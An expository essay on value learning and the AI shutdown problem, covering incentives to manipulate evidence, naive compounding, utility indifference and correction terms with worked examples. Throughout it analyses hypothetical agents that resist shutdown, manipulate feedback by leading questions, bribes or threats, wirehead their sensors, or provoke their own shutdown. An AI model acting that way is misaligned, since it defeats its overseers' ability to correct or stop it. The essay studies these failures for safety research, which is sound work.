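# Learning values from observation without an incentive to manipulate the observations

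## What it means for a utility function to depend on observations

In value learning, an AI system infers its goals from evidence about people, such as their answers, choices and corrections, instead of having its designers write the goals out in advance. Human values are very hard to put directly into code and mistakes could be serious, while a system that learns can at least take correction. But if observations determine what counts as success, the easiest way for the system to succeed may be to influence them. The system then has an *incentive to manipulate*, meaning that it expects more utility from an action because the action changes the evidence that determines its values. The problem arises even in a toy case where a machine should follow one goal if someone presses a button and another if nobody does, and there is no agreed solution to that case.

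### Utilities, histories and policies

Most work on the subject borrows its framework from decision theory. A *utility function* assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An action seldom guarantees a single outcome, so the agent averages the numbers, weighting each by the probability of that outcome given the action. This average is the action's *expected utility*, and an expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility.

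The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* illustrates the framework with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a dry walk has a utility of 10 without an umbrella and 8 with one, and a rainy walk has a utility of 0 without an umbrella and 6 with one. If the chance of rain is 40%, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, so someone who maximises expected utility takes it.

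An AI agent acts many times, so it needs a richer notion of outcome than wet or dry. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses a set-up in which the agent takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats this for a fixed number of turns. The full sequence of actions and observations is a *history*, written h. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each next action, given the history so far. The environment does the same for observations. Multiplying these probabilities along the whole sequence gives the probability of a complete history. A utility function can then assign a number to every complete history. P(h | a) is the probability of history h if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards.

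The agent has access to the world only through its observations, so it cannot check them directly against the facts. Anything it learns about human values must also come from those observations.

### Three designs

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, set out three kinds of agent that differ in what they add up. The *reward maximiser* is the usual agent of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The reward arrives as part of the observations, and the agent picks the action that maximises

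Σ_h P(h | a) × (the sum of the rewards in h).

Dewey objected that people do not aim to maximise a reward signal, so a very intelligent agent built to maximise one would often pursue goals that conflict with theirs. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one finds that it can alter its own sensor to report 1 whatever happens on the board, which researchers call *wireheading*.

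The second design does away with the reward's special status. The designer writes down one utility function U over histories, and the agent maximises

Σ_h P(h | a) U(h).

A history in which the agent has rewired its sensor can now get a low number, provided that U distinguishes such histories from others. The hard part is now writing U, which the designer has to do. Everitt and Hutter mention vague goals, such as making humans happy, and agents whose internal picture of the world is opaque, as in a neural network. With such agents, it may be very hard for a designer to say which internal states should get which numbers.

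Dewey's own proposal was the *value learner*. Here the designer supplies a pool of candidate utility functions together with a rule P(U | h), which says how probable each candidate is, given a history. That rule is the *learning process*, and it carries the designer's idea of what counts as evidence about the right utility function. The agent picks the action that maximises

Σ_h P(h | a) × Σ_U P(U | h) U(h).

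The outer sum runs over the histories that might follow the action. For each history, the inner sum averages the scores that the utility functions give it, weighting each function by how strongly the evidence in that same history supports it.

Dewey's formula takes its weights from the end of the history, not from what the agent believes now, and this affects what the agent chooses to do. *Value learners & wireheading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows why with a drone that is bringing a sandwich to a customer. The drone does not know whether the customer is at home or at work, but it can check. Suppose a delivery to the right place is worth 1, a delivery to the wrong place is worth 0, and checking reduces the score by 0.1. If the drone used its present weights, half on the "home" function and half on the "work" function, it would not check, because any delivery would score 0.5 without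 checking and 0.4 after checking. Under Dewey's formula, the histories in which the drone checks put all the weight on the correct function. Checking therefore scores 0.9 and delivering without checking scores 0.5, so the drone checks and delivers the sandwich to the right place.

So a goal that depends on an observation can be harmless and even useful. The right destination depends on where the customer is, and checking reveals the customer's location without changing it.

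### The inner sum is one fixed function

For any given history, though, the inner sum is just a number. The designer has fixed the rule P(U | h) and has fixed every candidate U, so nothing in the sum remains open once h is given. Call the result F:

F(h) = Σ_U P(U | h) U(h).

Dewey's formula then becomes Σ_h P(h | a) F(h), which is the second design with F in place of U. The agent maximises F throughout, even though it appears to revise its values as evidence comes in. *Value learners & wireheading* states that changing utility functions on the basis of interaction history "just gives you back a utility function", and Armstrong and colleagues make the same reduction in their own notation.

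F(h) can be high either because the agent did well by a utility function that the evidence was going to favour anyway, or because h contains evidence for a utility function that is easy to satisfy. F does not distinguish between these cases, so a maximiser of F has reason to steer towards histories of the second kind whenever they are easier to reach.

A change to the drone example shows the effect. Suppose the customer's office is across town, so that even a perfect delivery there scores only 0.4 under the "work" function, while a home delivery still scores 1 under the "home" function. The drone learns the destination by sending a text message, which again subtracts 0.1 from its score, and the learning process treats the reply as final. If the drone asks "Where are you?", half the customers reply "home" and half reply "work", so the expected score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.6. But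 if it can instead write "Bringing it to your home as usual, reply OK", and busy people reply OK without reading, then every history contains evidence for "home" and the expected score is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The drone therefore sends the second message, and every delivery counts as a success under F even though half the customers are at the office without a sandwich.

Everitt and Hutter make the same point more starkly with a value learner that looks sensible. Their agent treats the reward signal as evidence about an unknown true utility function. When it is in state s and sees reward r, it discards every candidate utility function that does not give s the value r. The remaining candidates all give s the value r, so the inner sum, their weighted average, equals the observed reward. The agent therefore ranks its actions exactly as a plain reward maximiser would, and it has just as much reason to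 tamper with the sensor. Everitt and Hutter had to restrict the agent's permitted actions to get a different result.

A better learning process could remove the incentive in the drone's case. If the rule P(U | h) treated an OK to the second message as no evidence of where the customer is, the reply would leave the weights at one half each. Flying home would then score 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and the drone would choose the honest question, which scores 0.6. Dewey relied on a similar condition. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, he noted that if the distribution over utility functions is well behaved, no deliberate action can raise the probability that a given one is true. The disagreement since has been about how much is needed to satisfy this condition. A rule that discounts every slanted question needs an accurate account of how each way of asking affects each person who answers, and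 the designer has to supply it before the agent starts. Armstrong and colleagues later turned the condition into formal tests of a learning process. They also observe that one cannot tell from F alone whether the process behind it was sound, so their tests examine the process rather than the agent's resulting behaviour.

### Why ordinary facts do not raise the problem

An agent that learns facts also cares how things turn out. The walker with the umbrella would rather it stayed dry, but jamming a barometer at "dry" never raises expected utility, because rain soaks the walker whatever the barometer reads. A perfectly accurate barometer lets the walker take the umbrella on exactly the rainy days, which raises expected utility from 7.2 to 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.4. If the walker jams the needle and remembers doing so, the reading carries no information and expected utility stays at 7.2. If the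 walker forgets and trusts the needle, the umbrella stays at home and expected utility drops to 6.

If the utilities instead depend on the needle, so that a walk counts as dry whenever the reading is "dry", then jamming the needle becomes the best available move. The value learner is in this second position if its learning process takes answers at face value, because it then uses the evidence to choose its action, and the same evidence determines the standard by which F scores the result.

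Probability theory has a principle that keeps factual learning honest. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, derives it in a few lines. Before an observation arrives, an agent that reasons by Bayes's rule must expect its future probability for a hypothesis to equal, on average, its present one:

P(rain | high reading) P(high reading) + P(rain | low reading) P(low reading) = P(rain).

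The agent may be sure that the reading will change its mind, but it cannot predict in which direction on balance, so it cannot plan to make itself believe a chosen conclusion. Everitt and Hutter use the example of looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not be evidence that there is milk, but seeing the milk should be. They compare manipulation to deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of one's own eyes.

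A rule for learning values need not obey this principle. A designer can write any P(U | h), including "whatever the customer replies is right", and the drone can predict which way a leading question will shift the values it learns under that rule. Armstrong points to another difference from factual learning. An agent already has values while it is learning others, and these affect how willing it is to learn and how likely it is to interfere. A designer can't avoid this by starting with an agent that has no values, because it would have no motive to do anything, including learn.

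### How an agent could steer the evidence

Armstrong considers an agent that learns its values simply by putting questions to people, and which has a good model of the people it questions. Such an agent could:

- choose whom to ask, and which question to put to which person
- choose when to ask, for instance when a respondent is tired or particularly alert
- use ambiguous wording, or exploit a term that it and the respondent understand differently
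- ask leading questions, or build hypothetical cases that draw out the answer it is after
- bribe or threaten a respondent
- take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

His example of a hypothetical case is the trolley problem. People tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train to kill one person than to pushing someone into the train's path, although the two cases are formally much alike. An agent that has to generalise from a few simple examples could ask about whichever version has an answer that generalises in the direction it prefers.

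The early items on this list are the hard ones to guard against. Any questioner has to choose whom to ask, when, and in what words, so the agent cannot be required to ask neutrally, and a ban on lying would leave most of these choices open. Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue in *REALab* that a system's actions can likewise influence how people later give feedback of any form. They describe an automated personal assistant that learns from its user's reports of satisfaction. It may do things that the user would not have endorsed at the start, and receive approval for them after influencing the user. Most reinforcement learning experiments at the time did not allow feedback that the system could influence, but Kumar and colleagues expected such feedback to become the norm in important applications.

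*Value learners & wireheading* proposes a quick check for any design, which is to ask whether pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains would have positive expected utility for the agent. The post applies the check to a program whose only job is to flag the 9s in a collection of handwritten digits while humans supply the updates to its utility function. A straightforward value learner fails even on this low-stakes task, because people with rewritten brains could supply whatever updates are easiest to satisfy.

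### Two requirements

Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online reference entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, sets two requirements for a solution. The utility function must depend on observations in a way that gives the AI no incentive to manipulate them, and the updates to the utility function must persist even after the AI becomes able to modify itself.

The second requirement rules out a simple design in which an agent searches for plans that score well under its current utility function, and a separate routine overwrites that function when new evidence comes in. The agent would correctly predict that it will stop pursuing its current function after the overwrite, so it would delete the routine if it could edit its own code. In Arbital's terms, the program is not *reflectively consistent*, because it would choose to rewrite itself given the chance. To avoid this, the search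 itself has to rank plans that keep the learning in place above plans that remove it.

Dewey's value learner does better on this second requirement than on the first. F is fixed from the start and already accounts for what each history's evidence would support, so in principle the agent gains nothing by deleting its learning process, though it may gain a good deal by steering the evidence. The ideal agent, which evaluates every possible history to the end, is stable in this way, but *Value learners & wireheading* points out that an approximation that looks only N steps ahead is not. At the next step, the agent would again look N steps ahead and spend effort on a moment that its present calculation ignores. Under the present calculation that effort is wasted, so the agent has a reason to rewrite itself to look N − 1 steps ahead next time, then N − 2, and so on.

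## The switch problem: two utility functions and one button

The simplest form of value learning has two candidate utility functions and one observation that decides between them. Arbital calls this the *switch problem*, in which an AI must change from one utility function to another when someone presses a button, subject to three conditions.

1. The AI wants to keep the button and the switching behaviour in place, even if it can modify itself.
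2. The AI does not try to prevent a press.
3. The AI does not try to cause a press.

The standard example is an off-switch. The AI does its normal work until someone presses the button, and after that its utility function rewards only a safe shutdown. Researchers call this version the *shutdown problem*. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist being turned off. Even without a survival instinct, an AI that makes paperclips can work out that it will make fewer of them once it is off.

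Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues formalized the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. They studied shutdown because it is a crude form of correction that fits into a small model. They did not expect anyone to use their techniques to build shutdown buttons into real machines.

### A model with three steps

The agent first takes an action a₁ from a finite list. The programmers then either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent receives an observation o, which is Pr if they pressed it and ¬Pr if they didn't. Finally, the agent takes an action a₂, and some of the choices for a₂ count as shutting down. A utility function U(a₁, o, a₂) scores the whole sequence.

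The agent plans backwards. For each first action a₁ and each observation, it works out which final action would score best. It then uses p(Pr; a₁), the probability of a press after a₁, to pick the first action with the highest expected score. Manipulation is possible in this model because the first action can change that probability.

The programmers supply two functions. U_N describes normal work. It is their first attempt at writing down their own goals and may contain mistakes, which is why they want a button. U_S rewards shutting down. In the simplest version it pays an amount c_high if the final action is a shutdown and a smaller amount c_low if it is anything else. The task is to combine U_N and U_S into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

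1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down after a press.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to cause a press.
4. U gives it an incentive to build helpers and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too, which matters once the agent can build or rewrite machines.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Without the last item, a machine that never does anything would solve the problem, since it is easy to switch off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) also requires the agent to pursue its goals competently when nobody is shutting it down. He adds the practical reason that if the only agents that accept shutdown are useless, developers may build useful agents that don't accept it.

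### Naive compounding

The obvious way to combine the functions is to let the observation choose between them:

U = U_N if the agent observes ¬Pr, and U = U_S if it observes Pr.

This meets the first desideratum. After the button is pressed, shutting down gives the agent a utility of c_high and everything else gives less, so the agent shuts down. The problem arises before the press, while the agent can still affect whether it happens.

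On its own, U_S ranks the final actions in the same order whether it assigns a shutdown 4 or 20, as long as it assigns the alternative less. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, never changes what an agent chooses. But once U_S and U_N are combined in one formula, the agent compares the world where the button is pressed with the world where it isn't, so the size of c_high matters a great deal.

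As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that normal operation is worth 10, that shutdown is worth 4, and that the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent simply carries on working. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Suppose it can also spend some of its effort on talking the programmers out of a press. This costs 1 unit of normal work and cuts the probability of a press to 0.1. Expected utility is then 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so the agent talks them out of it. (The cost counts only if work continues, because U_S pays 4 whatever the agent did earlier.)

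Now let shutdown be worth 20. If the agent carries on as normal, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15. Suppose it can alarm the programmers, which raises the probability of a press to 0.9 but again lowers its utility by 1 if the button isn't pressed. Its expected utility is then 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, so this time it tries to get itself switched off.

| Payoff for shutdown | Carry on working | Prevent the press | Cause the press |
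|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

Soares and colleagues prove the general result in two theorems. Theorem 1 concerns an action that is worse than the default by the standard of U_N but makes a press less likely. There is always a threshold such that, if c_high lies below it, the agent prefers that action to the default. Write v for the value of normal operation after the manipulation, χ for the manipulation's cost, q for the default probability of no press, and δ for the amount by which the manipulation raises that probability. Manipulating changes expected utility by

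δ × (v − c_high) − q × χ.

The first term is the gain from the extra chance of getting v instead of c_high, and the second is the loss in cases where work would have continued anyway. Setting the sum to zero gives the threshold, v − qχ/δ. In the example, the threshold is 9 − 0.5 × 1/0.4 = 7.75, well above the shutdown payoff of 4.

Theorem 2 covers the opposite case. If c_high is above some threshold, the agent prefers a costly action that makes a press more likely. The same algebra gives a threshold of 10.25 in the example. Soares and colleagues regard this failure as potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do deliberate harm to make the programmers press it.

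So any payoff between 7.75 and 10.25 keeps this agent away from the button, but the range depends on how much the agent loses by pressing it. If that loss falls from 1 to 0.1, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. If the agent loses nothing, only a payoff of exactly 10 removes its incentive to press the button, and the agent is then indifferent to pressing it.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) shows the same pair of failures in a gridworld, a small grid of tiles on which a simulated agent moves. The agent wants to reach a target tile. On the way it must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere on the grid can disable such requests. By default, the best policy is to walk straight to the target and refuse to shut down. If the designer penalises refusal, the agent detours to disable the requests. If the designer rewards acceptance, it loops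 back over the tile to trigger requests that would not otherwise occur.

### Why the designer cannot fix the payoff in advance

In the three-step model, Soares and colleagues get the right payoff by setting c_high equal to the highest utility the agent could get if nobody pressed the button, which is 10 in the example. To do this, a designer has to know that number when building the agent, and so has to foresee the best plan the agent will find. This is hard when the agent is supposed to find plans its designers would not think of.

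The number also changes while the agent runs. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts indifferent to the button and then wins the lottery. Suppose the designer fixed the shutdown payoff at 10, and the windfall raises the value of normal operation to 15. Carrying on is now worth 12.5 and preventing the press is worth 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 10 = 13.6, so the agent prevents the press. If a setback had instead cut the value of normal operation to 6, carrying on would be worth 8 and causing the press 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, so the agent would cause the press. The same fixed payoff can therefore produce either failure, depending on the agent's luck.

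Even without such swings, one payoff cannot balance several outcomes at once. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an online post, argues this by considering what the agent would spend resources on. A useful agent spends resources to get from a mediocre result A1 to a better result A2 when the button stays unpressed. We also want it to spend nothing on moving between either of these and B, the result after a press. If the agent ranks all its options, it will spend nothing on moving between two results only if it values them equally. But B cannot be as good as both A1 and A2 when A2 is better than A1.

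Thornley proves a general version and gives the example of an agent that can discover between 0 and 5 facts, in either a short run that ends in an early shutdown or a long one. For runs of equal length, the agent prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long run. If the agent's preferences are complete (it can rank any two options or call them equal) and transitive, it can be indifferent about at most 6 of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, and so cares whether the button is pressed.

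His theorems show that the difficulty also arises for agents that do not maximise expected utility, provided they meet a few weaker conditions, such as planning at least one step ahead and preferring a better chance of a better result. Such an agent will try to cause or prevent a press, depending on which result it prefers. Having to give something up does not reliably deter manipulation. Thornley shows that even a minimally patient agent will sometimes accept an early loss to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses. Patience is also part of what makes an agent useful. To escape these results, a designer has to build an agent that violates at least one of the conditions, for instance by leaving some options unranked.

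The designer could instead keep the naive compound and add a penalty for touching the button. This would work in Hudson's gridworld, where the designer could penalise both refusing the request and disabling it, but it fails when nobody can list every way of blocking a signal in advance. Soares and colleagues object more fundamentally that a penalised agent still gains from changing what the programmers believe, so it has a reason to search for a way to do so that the definition of manipulation doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. Thornley doubts that anyone could become confident that training had given an agent an aversion to manipulating the button that is general and strong enough to hold in all likely circumstances.

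The remaining option is to let the payoff vary with the agent's own expectations, by adding a compensating term that the agent recalculates as it goes.

### What the toy case keeps

The naive compound is a special case of F, the fixed function that Dewey's value learner maximises. If the only candidates are U_N and U_S, and the weight on U_S is 1 when the history contains a press and 0 otherwise, F is exactly the function that Soares and colleagues write down. An agent that persuades its programmers not to press the button is steering the evidence, as the delivery drone did with its leading text message.

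The model also isolates a problem with the relative scale of utility functions, which would arise with any larger set of candidates. Multiplying a candidate by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change what it recommends by itself, but inside F the multiplication changes which candidate the agent benefits from having the evidence support. The designer has one number to get right with two candidates and would have many more with a thousand.

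### What the toy case drops

In the model, the evidence is unambiguous. The agent either sees a button press or doesn't, and a one-line rule maps that observation to a utility function. But a value learner has to interpret remarks, choices and silences, so it can manipulate the interpretation as well as the evidence itself. For example, someone who tells a household robot to stop may want it to put down the vase, cancel the whole job or just be quiet for a minute. If the robot prefers one of these answers, it can influence which one it "learns" by choosing its follow-up question.

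The model also assumes that the agent is given both utility functions in advance. Soares and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic even for shutdown. If an AI is halfway through constructing a building when the button is pressed, stopping the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the structure might keep parts of the system active for days. In the general problem, the AI may need to end up with a utility function that nobody has written down.

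The model has only one observation, which comes at a known moment. In practice, people correct a system repeatedly, and each correction changes how much the next one is worth to the system. *Human Control* (2023), which treats shutdown as a one-step interaction, partly addresses this. At any moment in a longer process, one can treat all the agent's earlier decisions as its first decision and its present choice to obey or not as its second. Each moment then becomes a separate shutdown problem. The balancing must still hold at every moment, and Soares and colleagues note that with many actions and observations, a compensating term would need a separate correction for every partial history.

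Finally, the model assumes it is clear what counts as pressing the button and what counts as interfering with it. Comments on *a shutdown problem proposal* show that this is difficult to define. The post divides the agent into two subagents, each with a veto. One critic points out that a subagent could be certain about the button and still have reason to tamper with the signal that carries the button's state to the machinery. Someone replies that both subagents would want that signal to be accurate, since each acts as though the button will be in its favour. The critic also worries that the agent might copy itself without the part that transmits the signal.

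Interference is no easier to define. In an example from a comment under *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an AI whose goal is to make money for its owner persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such an AI. The owner now has a good reason never to press the button, and it is unclear whether the AI has earned money honestly or paid a bribe. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions in Theorem 1 don't settle such cases. An agent can also put effort into making its helpers safe, which reassures the programmers and makes them less likely to press the button, but nobody would call that manipulation.

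### Would a solution carry over?

Failure in the toy case is informative about any method meant to stop an agent from manipulating its evidence, whatever that evidence is, because two known utility functions and a visible button make about the easiest case there is. The toy case is a less fair test of methods that rely on what the evidence means, because the button press in the model carries no information about which outcomes are good.

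Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes this objection to Thornley's theorems. A person's request to shut down is a warning that continuing may be disastrous, and a sensible agent would take it into account. He compares the agent to his dog, which prefers to eat something foul until told to drop it, and then prefers to drop it. In the running example, suppose the agent concludes from the request that continued operation has a 10% chance of an outcome worth −100. Normal operation is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, which is less than the 4 it gets for shutdown, so the agent no longer has any reason to prevent the press.

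This helps only if U_N gives the disaster a low score. The button exists for cases in which the programmers got U_N wrong, and an agent whose U_N does not count the harm will have no reason to act on the warning. Thorstad replies that imperfect alignment is far from such indifference, and that anyone who assumes the indifference has to argue for it. That may be right for catastrophes, which are his subject, but errors in a learned utility function can be much smaller and still be worth correcting. He also drops the requirement that the agent should not cause its own shutdown, because he sees nothing wrong with an agent encouraging shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Value learning still needs that requirement, because its aim is to keep the agent from causing the evidence it learns from. With the numbers above, the agent would gain utility by causing the button to be pressed.

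A comment under Arbital's entry on utility indifference questions whether to work on the switch problem first. The commenter expects that once the rest of the control problem is solved, a principled treatment of uncertainty about values, or an AI that adopts its users' preferences about shutdown, would probably solve the switch problem too. On this view, balancing payoffs treats a symptom. The objection is reasonable as an argument about research priorities, but it does not provide a method, and both approaches presuppose most of what value learning is meant to achieve.

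It is more doubtful that success with a single button would transfer to richer instructions. *Human Control* calls solving the one-step case "likely key" to handling arbitrary instructions over many steps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) builds a formal link by placing shutdown inside an assistance game, a model in which a human and an AI share one utility function that only the human knows. Each act becomes a pair made up of an ordinary action and a single bit for shutdown. But in the thread under *a shutdown problem proposal*, a commenter accepts that two subagents with vetoes might solve the shutdown problem, then asks about requests to build a fusion plant, bake a chocolate cake or start a pottery company. If every possible request needs its own subagent, the number of subagents grows exponentially, and even if each has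 only a small chance of vetoing, at least one almost certainly will.

Two recent papers claim to meet most or all of the 2015 desiderata. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several utility functions in strict order of priority and puts the task last, so no amount of success at the task can make up for a breach of a higher-ranked function. It states a theorem of exact corrigibility for a single step and argues that corrigibility and benefit to humans are logically independent, since an assistant can respond to every intervention and still produce bad outcomes.

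Hudson lets the agent refuse any update to its goal without penalty. A new goal scores each action by its expected value under the old goal, calculated as if the agent refuses the update, whether or not it does. The new goal also adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent considers only this immediate score, so it gains nothing by putting effort into blocking an update. Hudson claims the construction satisfies every desideratum except the one about successor agents, for which he offers an extension. He concedes that it does not strictly discourage blocking updates when doing so involves no loss to the agent.

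Hudson's method is closer to value learning than the button is, because an update can install any goal, while a press can only select the second of two. It still relies on someone having correctly defined a designated channel. A person must also send a finished goal through that channel, so inferring a goal from ambiguous evidence, which is the purpose of a value learner, still happens outside the agent.

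## Paying the agent so that the button makes no difference to it

An agent that expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button has nothing to gain by influencing whether it is pressed. *Utility indifference* achieves this by adjusting the agent's utility if the button is pressed, adding whatever the agent would otherwise have lost from the press or subtracting whatever it would have gained.

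Armstrong (2010) proposed the idea in a short technical report, also titled *Utility indifference*. In his scenario, a person sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it is turning against humanity. A capable AI would neutralize the explosives, the detonator or the person before doing anything suspicious. But if it valued its own destruction as highly as success, seizing the detonator would only make its plan more complicated and more likely to fail.

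The construction needs a chance event that decides whether the explosives go off. The designer groups all possible worlds by their history up to that event. Each group E then splits into worlds where the explosives go off, E₁, and worlds where they don't, E₀. Write U(E₁) and U(E₀) for the average utility in each part. Every world ω in E₁ gets a new utility

v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀),

and all other worlds keep the old one. The average over E₁ is now the same as the average over E₀.

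Suppose, with invented numbers, that survival is worth 10 to an AI that has behaved well and 50 to one that has seized power, and that destruction is worth 0 to both. The change raises the value of destruction to 10 in the first case and 50 in the second. The AI therefore compares 10 with 50, as if the explosives could not go off, and tries to seize power. But it leaves the detonator alone, so the person can still use it. Armstrong's method stops the AI from planning around one safeguard, but doesn't improve the AI's goals. The designer needs to be able to edit u, but doesn't need to understand it.

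Armstrong recommended a quantum measurement as the chance event, partly so that its probability would stay fixed. He also worried about an AI that works out the result in advance. Such an AI would have to average over worlds it considers impossible, which means dividing zero by zero.

### The correction term

Soares and colleagues adapted the method to their three-step button model. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is U_N, as before. If someone does, it is U_S + f(a), where a is the agent's first action and

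f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

The first expectation is the value of normal work, given that the agent takes action a and then sees no press. Adding it as a bonus compensates the agent for the work it loses, which removes the reason to prevent a press. The second is the value the agent expects from U_S after a press. Subtracting it as a penalty removes the reason to cause a press.

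One can compute f without circularity, even though it depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. By the time the agent chooses its final action, its first action is in the past and f(a) is a constant, so the agent picks whichever final action maximises U_S alone. One can work out that action first, then the two expectations, and then f.

In the running example, with shutdown worth 4, the correction gives these results:

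| First action | Chance of a press | f(a) | Utility without a press | Utility with a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on working | 0.5 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 | 4 + 6 = 10 | **10** |
| Prevent the press | 0.1 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 9 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 |
| Cause the press | 0.9 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 9 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 |

The agent no longer gains by preventing the press, and either kind of manipulation leaves it 1 unit worse off. If the designer sets the shutdown payoff at 20, f(a) becomes −10 for carrying on and −11 for the other two actions, and the last column stays the same. The correction also adjusts when the value of normal operation changes. If that value rises to 15, carrying on is worth 15 and manipulation 14. If it falls to 6, they are worth 6 and 5.

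Three theorems state this in general. By Theorem 3, an agent that observes a button press chooses its final action just as a U_S-maximiser would, so it shuts down.

Theorem 4 concerns the first action. Write v(a) for E[U_N | no press; a]. Without a press, the agent expects v(a). With a press, it expects E[U_S | press; a] + f(a), which is also v(a). If q is the probability of no press, the total is

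q × v(a) + (1 − q) × v(a) = v(a).

Because the probability of a press has dropped out, the agent always prefers the action with the higher v(a) and won't give up even a tiny amount of normal work to shift that probability. It follows (Theorem 5) that until the agent sees the button, it acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser that believes nobody will press the button. If nobody does, it continues to maximise U_N.

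Because of the same cancellation, the agent will not give up anything to keep its shutdown behaviour working (Theorem 6). This matters most once the agent can build or rewrite machines.

### Managing the news

Theorem 4 shows that the agent will not give up utility to change the probability of a press. But v(a) is an average over only the cases in which nobody presses the button, so an agent can raise it by arranging for the button to be pressed in the bad cases.

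Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. U_N gives the agent 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, and the button has nothing to do with the coin, v(a) is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. But the agent could first build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then, if the button has not been pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so v(a) is 10 and the agent builds the arm.

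The coin still lands tails half the time. When it does, the arm presses the button, the agent shuts down, and the correction gives it the same utility as if the coin had landed heads. The agent has gained nothing under U_N, and it has caused its own shutdown, which the third desideratum forbids.

The good outcome can be arbitrarily unlikely. Suppose the agent can choose between a guaranteed 10 and a gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100 and otherwise nothing. The gamble alone is worth 0.1, but if an arm presses the button after every loss, its value under the corrected function is 100. An agent that can't reach its own button could commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that the programmers press the button for it. The agent can also have an incentive to prevent shutdown. If the programmers tend to shut it down when it receives very good news,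 it has a reason to change the programmers.

The agent treats a commitment to press the button after bad luck as though it prevented the bad luck. Soares and colleagues compare this to *evidential decision theory*, which rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. The philosopher David Lewis criticised the theory for recommending an irrational policy of "managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning, which asks what would have happened if the button had not been pressed, might fix the problem.

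### Paying at the moment of change

Armstrong published a different version in 2015, designed for agents whose values change repeatedly. The forum post *Proper value learning through indifference* explains the compensation with an analogy. A donor gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks that a pound given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. The donor should be willing to switch to Oxfam if somebody else gives £9 a day to the malaria charity, because £10 to Oxfam does as much good as the missing £1. By the same reasoning, the fair compensation for changing an agent's values is the amount that leaves it no better or worse off.

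The post also describes a mistake in an earlier formula, which used the old utility function v to score the agent's behaviour both before and after the change. Suppose the new function w is v − 10. The agent would act the same way under w as under v, so the earlier formula sets the payment at zero. But the agent's score drops by 10, so the agent resists a change that makes no practical difference. If w is v + 10, the agent will sacrifice up to 10 points to bring the change about. The corrected formula instead subtracts the score the agent expects under the new function.

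In the 2015 notation, the agent follows u until a signal tells it to follow v. The signal passes through a random process that has a minute chance of blocking it for good, which gives "no change" a definite meaning. If C stands for past payments, the agent starts with U = u + C, and when the signal arrives this becomes

U = v − E(v | change) + E(u | no change) + C.

The agent calculates these expectations when the change happens, using everything it knows by then. In the coin example, the coin has already landed tails when the arm presses the button, so normal work would have been worth 0, and the payment is based on that value. Building the arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, so the agent gains nothing by building it.

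Armstrong proves that such an agent acts only to maximise u before the change and only to maximise v afterwards, and that it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The agent is also indifferent to which new function it gets and to how well it will be able to maximise that function.

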